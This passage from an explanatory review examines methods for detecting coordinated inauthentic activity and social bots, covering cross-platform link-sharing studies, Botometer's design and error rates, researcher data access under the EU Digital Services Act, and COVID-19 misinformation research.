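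But a different algorithm, Infomap, put nearly everyone in the multiplex UK network into a few enormous groups, and merging the layers worked better.

A more basic problem, visible in the labeled Russian data, is that a method can separate a campaign from other communities very well without indicating which group is the campaign. The largest groups nearly always consisted almost entirely of campaign accounts or almost entirely of control accounts, which the researchers take as confirmation that the methods work. But in one merged network, controls made up all 475 members of one of the three largest groups and 97% of the 370 members of another. Without the labels, an analyst would have seen several tight groups and no indication of which was the Russian operation.

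The difficulty may be greater on platforms that encourage users to imitate each other. *Detecting Coordinated Behaviour on Video-First Platforms* (2025) used a network with several layers to study German TikTok videos about the European Parliament elections. The kinds of similarity that TikTok promotes produced larger networks, and the study concludes that a significant proportion of the matches were probably organic. Whether several weak signals add up to strong evidence depends on how independent they are.

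### A study of X, Facebook and Telegram

Links are especially useful for studying several platforms at once, because a web address is the same wherever it is posted. *Exposing Cross-Platform Coordinated Inauthentic Activity* (Cinus, Luceri and Minici, 2024) used shared links to look for campaigns before the 2024 US presidential election. Its data from May and June 2024 included 6.0 million posts by 178,379 accounts on X, 4.3 million messages from 15,537 Telegram channels, and 46,310 posts by 6,137 Facebook accounts, mainly pages and groups.

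They kept accounts that had shared at least ten different links, expanded shortened links to their full addresses, and dropped very common links and those that appeared fewer than five times. They then weighted the links by TF-IDF and calculated cosine similarities between accounts, first within each platform and then across platforms. The link comparison used no time window.

They classed an account as coordinated only if it had both strong ties and a high eigenvector centrality, a measure that is high for accounts tied to other well-connected accounts. They raised the two thresholds until the remaining groups were dense, with most of the possible ties within each group present. On Telegram, they set both thresholds at the 99th percentile, where the density of the loosest group jumped from 0.18 to 0.87. On Facebook, the 50th percentile for ties and the 45th for centrality were enough. An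 account could therefore count as coordinated on Facebook while standing out much less from the rest of its network than on Telegram.

The researchers compared the wording of posts only within each platform, because Telegram chat messages and Facebook posts differ too much in length and style. They used a language model to turn each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then linked accounts whose posts within a day of each other had an average similarity of at least 0.95.

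The link comparison found 33 coordinated channels on Telegram and 19 coordinated accounts on X. In the combined network, many Telegram channels and X accounts belonged to one large connected group, while the Facebook accounts were mostly separate. The cross-platform accounts' most shared site was The Gateway Pundit, a far-right outlet rated very low for accuracy.

The coordinated accounts made up about 1% of the Telegram accounts observed but posted nearly half of all links to Russian state-affiliated media. None of them was connected to a media organisation. Cinus and colleagues regard this as a sign of possible Russian interference, which is a reasonable lead to investigate. However, the links don't show who ran the accounts, and sympathisers would also share Russian media.

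The 19 accounts on X are less convincing evidence of coordination. They shared 880 links to Fox News and only 13 to their next most popular site. Many had similar profiles expressing religious and conservative values. They may have been working together, but they could also have been regular readers of the same news site.

The text comparison found 57 Telegram channels, 221 X accounts and 16 Facebook accounts. All 16 Facebook accounts belonged to The Young Turks, a left-leaning US media network, and the researchers found almost nothing misleading in their posts. Rogers and Righetti got a similar result for German newspapers, whose accounts were coordinated but showed no sign of deception.

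The study also used a classifier to estimate how much of the text was written by AI. AI-written posts were more common among coordinated accounts than among others on Telegram, but less common on Facebook. The classifier missed between a third and 44% of AI-written text in tests on samples from the three platforms, so it is better for comparing groups than for measuring the total.

### What the validation covers

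To validate the link method, Cinus and colleagues applied it to labelled accounts from 26 known campaigns in the collection that contains the Russian campaign. Precision was above 0.9 and recall was about 0.1. They chose this balance to avoid accusing ordinary users.

Precision can be lower on a live platform than on labelled data, because campaign accounts are much rarer there. If the method performed this well on the Russian campaign, it would flag about 329 campaign accounts and 37 of the 31,303 controls, a false-positive rate of 0.12%. At the same false-positive rate among the 178,379 accounts in the X data, a search for a 200-account campaign would find 20 of its members and about 208 other accounts, so precision would be about 9%.

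All 26 campaigns also took place on Twitter, so the test does not measure how often the study's new kind of tie, between an X account and a Telegram channel, is correct.

Low recall also complicates another of the study's findings. Very few accounts appeared in both the link and text comparisons: 1.3% on Telegram, 0.5% on X and none on Facebook. The researchers conclude that different networks use different tactics. But if two detectors each found a random 10% of the same campaign, only 1% of its accounts would appear in both lists, or about 5% of all the accounts found. The overlaps in the study are smaller than that, so the researchers may be right, but low recall could explain much of the lack of overlap even if every account used both tactics.

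### Why matching across platforms is hard

Platforms don't share a system for identifying accounts. One person may use different names on X and Telegram, and two strangers may use the same name. A tie between accounts on different platforms shows only that they shared similar material, not that one operator controls both. Mannocci and colleagues suggest in their survey that researchers can partly avoid this problem by building networks of similar posts instead of accounts, but they still need to identify the people responsible.

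Users also do different things on different platforms. TikTok has duets and stitches, in which a user builds a video around someone else's, while a Telegram channel broadcasts messages to subscribers. The survey distinguishes campaigns that behave similarly on every platform from those that use each platform for a different purpose. People organising a hate attack, for example, might plan it in a private messaging group and then flood another site with comments. A detector would have to look for people joining the group and for synchronised comments on the other site. The survey now covers 125 papers and lists only ten that analyse more than one platform.

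Delays also make it harder to compare accounts across platforms. A time window of 30 seconds may make sense for Facebook pages that share a breaking story, but a link may appear on X hours after it appears on Telegram, even if the same person posts it in both places. Without a time window, the analyst can catch these delayed matches but can't tell them apart from ordinary copying. If a popular Telegram channel posts 20 unusual links and a subscriber copies them all to X, the two accounts will look almost identical.

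The TF-IDF weights depend on how the analyst combines the platforms. Suppose half the 6,137 Facebook accounts in the election study had shared a link that nobody shared on the other platforms. If the analyst calculates weights from Facebook alone, the link is common and each share has a weight of only 0.69. Pooling these accounts with the 194,000 from X and Telegram makes the link rare and raises the weight to 4.2. Cinus and colleagues acknowledge that combining networks with different distributions of similarity could favour some platforms over others.

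### What data researchers can obtain in late 2026

Nobody could now repeat the election study in the same way, because its Facebook data came from CrowdTangle, which Meta has since closed and replaced with a content library. X also began charging for data that Twitter had given researchers free. Duncan Allen of the research group Democracy Reporting International puts the cost to academics at "hundreds of dollars a month", according to Too Long Didn't Read's *Big Tech Accused of Stonewalling European Social Media Researchers*.

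The main legal remedy is Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA). It applies only to platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU, as the political communication researcher Ulrike Klinger explains. These include X, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. Telegram was not among the companies listed when the EU adopted its detailed rules on access to internal data in July 2025, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission details procedures for researchers to access data from major platforms*. For Telegram, the election study used the company's own interface for downloading public messages.

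Under the law, researchers apply directly to the platform for public data. If they need non-public data, they can ask a national regulator for the status of "vetted researcher". The European Commission (2025) requires applicants to belong to a research institution, study what the law calls "systemic" risks to society, and publish their results free of charge. The device and login records that could connect accounts on one platform are non-public, so researchers would need this status to get them.

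Few researchers have used it so far. The European Commission (2026) reports that regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, most of them for data from social media platforms.

The Commission fined X €120 million under the DSA, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. Tech Policy Press' *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* reports that X interpreted the eligibility rules too narrowly, reviewed applications inadequately, set quotas too low and prohibited researchers from collecting public data independently. The Commission has also preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok may have broken the rules on public data, and could fine them up to 6% of worldwide turnover, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. Democracy Reporting International (2025) reviewed access to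 seven companies' data that December and found progress in some areas but significant barriers in others.

Researchers who do get access receive only part of the data that an ordinary browser receives. TikTok's research interface provides 32 of the 186 data fields its website sends, and Instagram's provides 100 of 236, according to Tech Policy Press' *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*. The missing fields include moderation decisions and labels for AI-generated content. Meta allows 1,000 queries a week, which a researcher could use up by collecting the comments on a few viral posts.

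Quotas especially harm research on coordination, because researchers can see a co-action only if they have both posts. A researcher with a random tenth of all posts will have both posts from only one co-action in a hundred.

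## How accounts are scored for automation, and how often the scores are wrong

Researchers can calculate an automation score for one account at a time, so they don't need data from both accounts in a co-action. The best-known program for this is Botometer, which Indiana University's Observatory on Social Media (OSoMe) built for Twitter. In 2022 it handled about 250,000 queries a day, according to its developers' tutorial, *Botometer 101* (Yang, Ferrara and Menczer, 2022).

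### From labelled accounts to a score

Botometer is a supervised classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort new cases. The tutorial describes version 4, which came out in 2020 and works roughly like this:

1. Researchers assemble Twitter accounts that somebody has already labelled as human or bot.
2. The program converts each account into more than 1,000 numbers, called features. They describe its profile, its connections, its place in networks of retweets and mentions, the timing of its posts, its wording and its emotional tone.
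3. A random forest learns which features separate the two groups. It consists of many decision trees, each of which asks a series of yes/no questions about the features and ends in a vote for "bot" or "human".
4. To score a new account, the program takes its 200 most recent tweets and other people's tweets mentioning it, calculates the same features and counts the votes. If 70 of 100 trees vote "bot", the score is 0.7.

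A score of 0.7 means that the account looks more like the bots in the training data than like the humans, not that it has a 70% chance of being a bot. The score therefore depends heavily on which accounts are in the training data. The 14 datasets used for version 4 contain about 37,600 bots and 26,400 humans. Nearly half of the bots (17,882) came from a single group that spread links to scam sites, and more than a fifth of the humans (5,918) are celebrities.

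In half of the datasets, people looked at the accounts and decided how to label them. In one of these, the annotators agreed only 75% of the time. Yang and colleagues acknowledge in the tutorial that the field has no agreed definition of a social bot, and that even experienced researchers struggle to classify accounts in the grey area between human and bot.

Version 4 also combines several random forests. *Detection of Novel Social Bots by Ensembles of Specialized Classifiers* (Sayyadiharikandeh, Varol and colleagues, 2020) found that human accounts look much the same from one dataset to the next, while different kinds of bot have different telltale features. For example, fake followers follow far more accounts than follow them back, and old-fashioned spambots use a lot of adjectives. Version 4 therefore has one general forest and several specialists, each trained on one kind of bot, and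 uses the score from whichever forest gives the clearest result.

Suppose the general forest gives an account 0.25, and the highest specialist score is 0.80, from the forest for fake followers. The general forest's score for "human" is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. This is lower than 0.80, so the account scores 0.80. If the general forest had given the account 0.15, its score for "human" would have been 0.85, which is higher than 0.80, and the account would have scored 0.15. Borderline accounts can therefore jump from one end of the scale to the other, which helps explain why version 4's scores tend to cluster in two groups.

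### A faster version that uses only profiles

Twitter limited how many tweets a researcher could fetch, which kept Botometer to 43,200 accounts a day. *Scalable and Generalizable Social Bot Detection through Data Selection* (Yang, Varol and colleagues, 2019) introduced what became BotometerLite, which could check 8.6 million accounts a day.

BotometerLite uses just 20 features, all from the profile data that Twitter attached to every tweet. They include the number of posts, followers and likes, how fast each of these has grown, the length of the account's names and how many digits they contain. One feature measures whether a username looks like a random string. The researchers worked out how common each pair of neighbouring characters was in two million usernames. A name with m such pairs then gets the score

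likelihood = (p₁ · p₂ · … · pₘ)^(1/m)

where each p is the frequency of one pair. A name made of ordinary syllables scores higher than a jumble of letters and digits.

The researchers also found that more training data could make the classifier worse, because some datasets contradicted each other. They trained a model on each of 247 combinations of eight datasets, ranked the models on six tests, and chose the one with the best ranks overall. That model was trained on only five of the datasets, without the scam-link group that supplies nearly half of Botometer's bots.

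The AUC measures how well the model separated bots from humans. It is the probability that a randomly chosen bot scores higher than a randomly chosen human. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. On four datasets that the model had not trained on, the AUC was 0.99, 0.99, 0.68 and 0.60. The two poor results came from hand-labelled datasets with more varied behaviour.

Yang and colleagues say that BotometerLite evaluates each account individually and so cannot detect coordination. They left one dataset out of the selection process because its compilers had identified the bots by their similar timelines.

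The two tools don't always agree. On 100,000 random accounts, BotometerLite's ranking had a correlation of only 0.60 with the ranking from the version of Botometer then in use. *Botometer V4*, the developers' announcement from CNetS, leaves users to decide which tool suits their purpose.

### Choosing a threshold

Counting bots requires choosing a score above which an account is treated as a bot. The usual choice is 0.5, but published studies have used thresholds from 0.43 to 0.8. BotometerLite's best threshold was 0.48 on familiar datasets and 0.32 on unfamiliar ones, where it gave a precision of 88% and a recall of 68%.

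The choice of threshold can reverse a study's conclusion. In the tutorial, Yang and colleagues compare tweets about two cryptocurrencies, Shiba Inu and Floki, with tweets about Apple shares. At a threshold of 0.5, likely bots posted a larger share of the tweets about each cryptocurrency than about Apple. At 0.7, Apple had the largest share of tweets from likely bots. The cryptocurrency scores were bunched around 0.6, so most of the accounts behind them counted as bots at 0.5 but as humans at 0.7.

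Both results correctly describe the same scores. The developers advise trying several thresholds, or comparing the whole distribution of scores between two groups of accounts instead. Critics also doubt the second suggestion, because groups made up entirely of humans can have quite different distributions.

### What still runs in 2026

Botometer no longer scores live accounts. *Social Bots* (Yang, Varol and colleagues, 2023) reports that Twitter ended free access to its data in 2023, after Elon Musk bought the company. The replacement, Botometer X, returns stored BotometerLite scores based on data from before June 2023, according to OSoMe's *Botometer X Python API* (2024). Users can also calculate new scores if they supply the data themselves, according to Indiana University's catalogue entry *Botometer Pro Api*.

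A researcher who looks up an account opened in 2025 will therefore find no stored score. Someone who pays for X's data could calculate one, but the classifier would compare today's accounts with accounts that people labelled in 2019 or earlier. Some features have also changed meaning. BotometerLite treats a verification badge as a sign of a human, but X now sells badges. Neither tool was built for Facebook, Instagram, TikTok or Telegram.

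Researchers still publish work based on the scores. *Deterrence Effects of Social Media Interventions on Health Misinformation Dissemination* (2026) used Botometer to sort 96,836 Twitter accounts that had endorsed misinformation about cancer. It repeated its calculations at every threshold from 2.5 to 4 on Botometer's five-point scale, in steps of 0.1. But a third of the accounts had no score, mostly because Twitter had suspended them or they no longer existed. Bots are probably more common among the unscored accounts, and changing the threshold can't correct for that.

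### When automated accounts are rare

Bots, like campaign accounts, can be so rare that false positives outnumber correct detections. Suppose 5% of 10,000 accounts are automated, and a detector flags 90% of the automated accounts (its sensitivity, or recall) and does not flag 90% of the others (its specificity). It will flag 450 of the 500 automated accounts and 950 of the 9,500 others. Of the 1,400 flagged accounts, 450 are automated, so precision is 32%.

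The same detector looks excellent in a test where half the accounts are bots:

| Automated accounts per 10,000 | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,500 | 500 | 90% |
| 1,500 | 1,350 | 850 | 61% |
| 500 | 450 | 950 | 32% |
| 100 | 90 | 990 | 8% |

Nobody outside the company knows what share of Twitter accounts are bots. Several of Botometer's developers estimated in 2017 that 9% to 15% of active accounts were. Twitter said that bots made up fewer than 5% of the users it could make money from, and Musk said the true figure was much higher. The share among accounts discussing a particular topic could be different.

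Botometer's developers did try to deal with this problem. From version 3 onwards, the tool also returned a "complete automation probability", which combines the score with an assumption about how common bots are. It uses Bayes' theorem:

P(bot | score) = P(bot) · P(score | bot) / [P(bot) · P(score | bot) + P(human) · P(score | human)]

If a score is nine times as common among bots as among humans, and 15% of accounts are bots, an account with that score has a 61% chance of being a bot. If only 5% of accounts are bots, the chance is 32%. Version 3 set P(bot) at 15%, the top of the developers' estimated range, so its probabilities are too high wherever bots are rarer than that.

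The tutorial confuses two kinds of error when it explains this number. In its example, 90% of the accounts above a threshold are bots, and it calls the remaining 10% the false-positive rate. But the false-positive rate is the share of all humans that a detector flags. In the example with 500 bots, a detector with a false-positive rate of 10% would be wrong about 68% of the accounts it flagged. Readers who confuse the two measures will badly misjudge how many flagged accounts are human.

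### The test on politicians

The best-known independent test of Botometer allowed for how rare bots are. In *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020) collected daily version 3 scores over three months in 2019 for 4,134 accounts, most of which a person could have quickly identified as human or bot. For humans, they used members of the US Congress and the German parliament. Most of their bots came from Botwiki, a catalogue of creative and openly automated accounts. They also included accounts that Botometer's developers had labelled.

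Botometer's AUC was 0.93 for separating US politicians from the mostly English-language bots, but only 0.76 for separating German politicians from German bots. The researchers resampled the accounts so that 15% were bots and applied a score threshold of 0.76, which an earlier study of German politics had used. Across all the data, precision was 59% and recall was 20%. For German politicians and the mostly English-language bots, precision fell to 24% and recall to 10%.

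The figures for all the data imply that Botometer flagged about 2.5% of the humans. Even this low rate produced many false positives, because humans outnumbered bots by nearly six to one. If 5% of the accounts had been bots instead of 15%, the same error rates would have given a precision of about 30%.

Scores were also unstable. During the three months, 27% of the Botwiki-type bots had scores both above and below 0.76, as did 7% of the German politicians. Two studies that scored the same accounts a week apart might therefore have identified different ones as bots. The developers' tutorial includes a chart of one account's score, which rises and falls as new tweets replace old ones among the latest 200.

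Botometer's developers, Sayyadiharikandeh and colleagues, replied in the paper that introduced version 4. They accepted that version 3 produced too many false positives and false negatives, but argued that the test exaggerated the false positives because politicians often have media teams who schedule posts with software, so some accounts counted as human might have been partly automated. The developers also pointed out that the test left out suspended accounts.

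Rauchfleisch and Kaiser later checked the 27 politicians whom Botometer had flagged. They found automation in one account, whose owner had set it to copy her Facebook posts to Twitter. Most of the others had hardly tweeted. This seems to settle the argument about politicians in the critics' favour, and it fits the admission in the tutorial that Botometer sometimes has trouble with inactive accounts. It does not answer the developers' objection that leaving out suspended accounts might have made both precision and recall look lower than they were.

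Version 4 raised average recall across six test datasets from 42% to 84% and average precision from 52% to 64%. In the combined test data, where just over half of the accounts were bots, its precision was 70% and its recall 86%, so it must have flagged about 39% of the humans as bots. If only 15% of the accounts had been bots, the same error rates would have given a precision of about 28%.

That calculation probably underrates the finished tool. Nearly three-quarters of the combined data came from one dataset about stock trading, which the developers later added to the training data. Researchers had identified the bots in that dataset by their coordination. The calculation still shows that a precision of 70% means little unless the reader also knows the share of bots in the test.

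In *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* (2022), Gallwitz and Kreil inspected hundreds of accounts that published studies had counted as social bots and found no social bots among them. They defined a social bot as a malicious automated account that can produce content and interact with people on its own. This definition is narrower than Botometer's and excludes, for example, an openly automated weather account.

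The inspectors may have missed a few bots among the hundreds of accounts, because people are bad at recognising social bots. *Bots and Misinformation Spread on Social Media* (Himelein-Wachowiak, Giorgi and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which human raters recognised fewer than 25% of social bots, although they identified 92% of genuine accounts and 91% of traditional spambots. But an inspector with a one-in-four chance of recognising each bot would have only about a 0.3% chance of missing all of 20 bots. If there had been many bots, the inspectors would probably have noticed at least some of them, unless the bots were much more convincing than those in the experiment.

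The same experiment raises a problem for Botometer. If people usually mistake social bots for humans, then datasets labelled by human judgement will contain social bots marked as human, and a classifier trained on them will repeat the mistake.

### Benchmarks that are too easy

Many bot detectors have better published results than Botometer had on politicians. Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023) investigated why in *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*. They took widely used datasets of labelled Twitter accounts and tried to separate bots from humans in each one, using a decision tree with at most four yes/no questions per account.

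On one popular dataset, a decision tree with a single question reached 98% accuracy, two percentage points below the best deep neural network. One question that works is whether the account has ever used the word "earthquake", because the human examples came from an earlier project that looked for people tweeting about natural disasters. On another dataset, asking whether an account was verified gave 82% accuracy, five points below the best model. The people who built that dataset started with well-known verified users and automatically labelled verified accounts as human.

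Shortcuts like these often fail on other datasets. Hays and colleagues trained random forests on nine of ten datasets and tested them on the tenth, leaving out each dataset in turn. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of bots and the share of humans classified correctly. Guessing gives 50%. The classifiers scored between 52% and 57% on six of the datasets and above 75% on only three. The researchers attribute the three higher scores to datasets that shared accounts or were collected in similar ways.

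Their findings also count against version 4's premise that each dataset represents one kind of bot. Simple rules could tell which dataset a bot came from, even among bots of the same kind. If simple rules can separate two collections of spambots, neither is likely to represent spambots in general.

When the researchers trained a classifier on one dataset and tested it on another, they used only the number of followers, accounts followed, posts and lists, because nearly all the datasets recorded these. They did not test Botometer directly, and its thousand features might transfer better. But Botometer's developers found the same weakness using far more information. In the BotometerLite paper, for some pairs of datasets, a classifier trained on one did worse than guessing on the other (an AUC below 0.5).

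In their tutorial, published a year before Hays and colleagues' paper, the developers accuse some critics of selecting small sets of accounts with many false positives to argue that no detector is valid or that social bots don't exist. This is a fair objection to anyone who draws such sweeping conclusions from a handful of mistakes. It doesn't apply to Hays and colleagues, who included the public datasets that several peer-reviewed papers had used and never argued that bots don't exist.

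The two sides give similar practical advice. In their handbook chapter, Yang and colleagues recommend labelling a sample of accounts from the discussion under study and training a classifier on them, though they admit that this is often not feasible. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser also want researchers to check flagged accounts by hand. Both methods work only if people can recognise automated accounts, which is doubtful for social bots and even more doubtful for accounts that use a language model.

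### Accounts run by language models

The "fox8" botnet, which Yang and Menczer described in 2023, was an early network of 1,140 Twitter accounts that appeared to use ChatGPT to write posts promoting suspicious websites. Some of the accounts revealed this by posting the chatbot's standard phrases about being an AI language model. Programs that detect machine-written text could not reliably distinguish the accounts from human ones, but the accounts replied to and retweeted each other so much that they could be identified by their coordination.

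The study is useful evidence that at least one such network was operating in the first months of ChatGPT. It provides little evidence of how common they were, because the researchers could only find one whose operators had carelessly let it post its own error messages.

*TeleTwin* reports that detectors trained on older datasets lost accuracy on bots run by language models in BotSim, a simulated social network. The language models may not be the cause, because Hays and colleagues found that classifiers trained on one dataset of ordinary 2010s bots did little better than guessing on another. To show that language models make bots harder to detect, a test would have to find a larger drop in accuracy than an unfamiliar set of scripted bots causes. Simulated accounts may also differ from real ones in ways that have nothing to do with detection.

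BotometerLite doesn't analyse the text of posts, so replacing a script's repetitive messages with fluent ones would not by itself change an account's score. The score depends on how often the account posts, how quickly it gains followers and what its profile looks like, so an agent that posts all day might still stand out.

The full version of Botometer uses wording and emotional tone, and version 4 used them to recognise several kinds of bot. It was trained on accounts whose operators had no access to modern language models. A fluent agent may therefore be missed because it lacks the features that distinguished older bots, while a person who schedules posts and repeats slogans may be flagged for having them. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out.

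### When honest users have agents too

Even a perfect detector of automation would become less useful for finding deception, because ordinary people have begun to use agents. According to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg said in October 2026 that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts with Muse, Meta's personal agent, in a month and a half. Fortune reports in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026) that OpenAI's agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send email and buy things through the accounts their users connect.

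In the base-rate example of 10,000 accounts, suppose that 50 of the 500 automated accounts belong to a deceptive campaign and the other 450 are harmless. The detector flags 45 of the campaign's accounts, 405 harmless automated accounts and 950 accounts that are not automated. The campaign makes up 3.2% of the 1,400 flagged accounts.

Now suppose that 2,550 more people let an agent run their accounts. The detector flags 2,745 automated accounts and 695 others, so its precision at finding automation, the usual measure, rises from 32% to 80%. But still only 45 of the flagged accounts belong to the campaign, which is now 1.3% of them. An investigator would have to check more than twice as many accounts as before to find the same campaign.

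Personal agents also make it harder to define the correct score. If someone connects a ten-year-old social media account to an agent, the account keeps its history, friends and owner. The owner might write 150 of the latest 200 posts and leave the other 50 to the agent, then reverse the split a month later. Botometer's training data labels each account as either human or bot, and neither label fits this one.

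## What the COVID-19 misinformation studies found

During the pandemic, researchers used these signals to look for organised efforts to spread false claims about the virus. They repeatedly found accounts that shared the same material unusually quickly or relied on unusually similar sources. However, they disagreed, on much the same evidence, about whether bots, political communities or media companies were behind the accounts.

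### Fast posting in Facebook groups

The boldest claim about bots concerned a Danish trial of face masks. The trial was published in a medical journal on 18 November 2020 and became one of the most widely shared research articles ever. *Spread of Misinformation About Face Masks and COVID-19 by Automated Software on Facebook* (Ayers, Chu and colleagues, 2021) identified 563 public Facebook groups where someone had posted a link to the trial. The study used CrowdTangle to download all 299,925 available posts from these groups over five days.

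The researchers assumed that identical links posted in close succession suggest automated software. They looked for pairs of groups that had received the same links at least five times, with at least half of these links arriving less than 10 seconds apart. They called the 169 groups in such pairs "most affected by automation". They compared these with the 58 groups that had the longest delays between identical links, roughly the slowest tenth.

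Identical links appeared an average of 4.28 seconds apart in the most affected groups and 4.35 hours apart in the least affected. The researchers had used these delays to choose the groups, so the contrast is less informative than it looks. If gaps of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9 seconds were equally common, they would average 4.5 seconds with a standard deviation of 2.9, compared with 3.02 in the study. One would therefore expect an average of around four seconds from almost any set of gaps shorter than 10 seconds, whoever did the posting.

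The share of groups that met the rule at all, 30%, is more informative. But a pair of groups could qualify with three fast matches out of five, and these groups averaged more than 100 posts a day. Requiring half of the matches to be fast at least prevents two groups from qualifying merely because they share hundreds of links.

Even if none of the matches were accidental, people could have produced them without bots. The 2022 Italian election study found that a few enthusiastic members can post the same link to one group after another. Someone with several groups open in browser tabs could do this every few seconds, and CrowdTangle would show only the names of the groups. A program posting to all the groups at once would tend to leave almost no time between posts, but one that paused between posts would look much like a person posting by hand.

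Ayers and colleagues cite two earlier papers to support the inference from rapid sharing to automated software. One, a study of the 2018 and 2019 Italian elections, used rapid sharing as evidence of coordination and didn't test whether the accounts were automated. The mask study is suitably cautious in places. The researchers describe a campaign that "presumably" used automated software and acknowledge that they could not determine who organised it.

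News coverage was less cautious. CIDRAP's *Ghosts in the machine* reported that the study suggested malicious bots were the "primary drivers" of COVID-19 misinformation. The study examined posts about one article over five days and did not compare bots with any other source of misinformation.

### Posts about the mask trial

The 563 groups contained 712 posts linking to the trial, of which 279 were in the fast groups and 62 in the slow ones. Two of the researchers read the posts that were still available and recorded whether each one claimed that masks harm the wearer or made conspiratorial claims about the trial. They did not label the 371 posts in the remaining groups.

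| Content of the post | Fast groups (262 posts) | Slow groups (59 posts) |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed that masks harm the wearer | 19.8% | 8.5% |
| Made conspiratorial claims | 50.8% | 20.3% |
| Did neither | 43.9% | 72.9% |

Conspiratorial claims were 2.5 times as common in the fast groups as in the slow groups, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 4.5. Claims of harm were 2.3 times as common, but this difference is less certain because the interval runs from 1.0 to 6.5 and the figure for the slow groups represents only five posts.

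Both intervals may also be too narrow. If one person pasted the same message into twenty groups, the study would count twenty posts, although they reflect a single decision. Such repeated posting is especially likely in the fast groups, since the researchers selected them for receiving identical links at nearly the same time.

A bigger problem is that the researchers classified groups, not posts, as affected by automation. A group could qualify because of links unrelated to masks. If an ordinary member of that group then typed out a conspiracy theory about the trial, the post would count towards the 50.8%. The study is decent evidence that conspiracy theories were more common in groups where links arrived in rapid succession, but it doesn't show that software posted them. Groups with very active, partisan members could easily have both more rapid link sharing and more conspiracy theories.

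The definition of misinformation was also narrow. One post that the researchers cite as making neither claim said that the trial demonstrated the "complete uselessness" of masks outdoors. The sources reporting the study disagree about what the trial showed. Ayers and colleagues write that it demonstrated the importance of masks as a public health measure, while CIDRAP writes that it showed no benefit from them. A broader definition could have widened or narrowed the gap between the two sets of groups.

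What platforms should do about the posts depends partly on whether they came from bots. David Broniatowski, who developed the mixture model for link sharing and co-authored the mask study, told reporters that "silencing automated propaganda is something everyone can and should support", unlike censoring actual people. The distinction is reasonable, but a platform that relied on the study's timing rule to tell bots from people could silence some people by mistake.

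### The same speed, interpreted as mobilisation

Anatoliy Gruzd, Philip Mai and Felipe Bonow Soares found similar behaviour on Facebook but interpreted it very differently. Their study, *How coordinated link sharing behavior and partisans’ narrative framing fan the spread*, concerns a press conference that America's Frontline Doctors held in Washington in July 2020. One speaker, Stella Immanuel, promoted the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine as a cure for COVID-19. Millions of people watched the recordings, and platforms began removing them within hours.

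Gruzd and colleagues collected 7,737 public posts that mentioned Immanuel over three days and ran CooRnet on them. CooRnet set the time window at 71 seconds and connected 1,390 pages and groups through 64,252 ties.

The study reports that 2,484 of the 7,737 posts, or 36.8%, were coordinated, but the correct percentage is 32.1%. To get 36.8%, the total would have to be about 6,750, which might be the number of posts that contained a link. The count of 2,484 is probably right because it fits the study's reported average of 24.8 shares per coordinated post and total of just over 61,000 shares. Social Media Lab's *Birds of a Feather Flock Together and also Spread COVID-19 Misinformation Together*, the team's own summary, repeats the incorrect percentage.

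The more serious problem is that CooRnet is supposed to detect entities that coincide repeatedly, and most of these entities had few opportunities to do so. They averaged only 1.8 coordinated posts each. If every entity in the network made at least one of the 2,484 posts, at least 296 made only one, so each one's ties to other entities must all come from a single link.

A large number of ties can also come from very few events. If 100 groups post the same video within one time window, they form 4,950 ties. This seems to have happened in parts of the network. In the French cluster, 77.2% of the posts linked to the same Facebook post, which contained a video that is no longer available. If supporters of a drug all want to share a video on the same day, their sharing it at nearly the same time is weak evidence that they are following instructions.

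The clusters identified by timing included groups on both sides of American politics, some spreading the claim and others rebutting it. Pro-Trump, QAnon and anti-vaccination groups mostly shared the press conference and favourable coverage of it. Groups with names such as "Joe Biden For President" shared CNN and Huffington Post reports that warned about health misinformation.

Gruzd and colleagues checked 18 months later which pages and groups still existed. About 23% of those in the right-wing clusters were unavailable, compared with 20.8% in the left-wing clusters and 17% in the whole network. If Facebook's removals had been a good indicator of who spread misinformation, the gap between the two sides would probably have been much larger. Owners can also delete their own groups, so Facebook may not have removed all the missing ones.

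The right-wing and left-wing clusters shared at similar speeds, so the researchers had to look at what they shared to tell them apart. In the right-wing clusters, 43.2% of coordinated posts linked to social media posts that had since disappeared, and only 3.5% linked to mainstream media. In the left-wing clusters, 22% linked to mainstream media.

The researchers interpret the clusters as mobilised communities of like-minded people, but they also call rapid link sharing a "tactic" and conclude that the pro-Trump, QAnon and anti-vaccination accounts were "acting in concert". The evidence fits the first interpretation better, because nothing in the data shows that the groups had agreed on anything, and a widely watched press conference gave them all a reason to post at once.

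Gruzd and colleagues also reinterpret the mask study, citing it as evidence that *coordinated* accounts spread conspiracy theories without mentioning its conclusion that the accounts were automated. Their reading is more defensible given the timing data.

### Coordinated support for vaccines

If rapid sharing were a sign of manipulation, it should be much rarer among people sharing reliable health information. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The spread of pro- and anti-vaccine views by coordinated communities on facebook*, using 3,469,719 public posts from the United Kingdom and the United States. They trained a language model to sort posts into those for and against vaccination, then ran CooRnet on each group in each country.

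They found plenty of coordination on both sides. In the UK, the anti-vaccine network was denser and attracted more engagement, while in the US the pro-vaccine network did. A summary on Giglietto's research site gives the share of each network that CooRnet classed as coordinated and the share of links that fact-checking confirmed as true:

| Network | Coordinated entities | Links rated true |
|---|---|---|
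| UK, anti-vaccine | 61.5% | 9.6% |
| UK, pro-vaccine | 38.5% | 45.6% |
| US, anti-vaccine | 49.8% | 12% |
| US, pro-vaccine | 57.6% | 40.4% |

In the US, an investigator who treated coordination as a sign of anti-vaccine manipulation would therefore have done worse than guessing. Pro-vaccine pages often shared material from health authorities such as Britain's National Health Service and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Health authorities presumably want as many pages as possible to share new guidance immediately.

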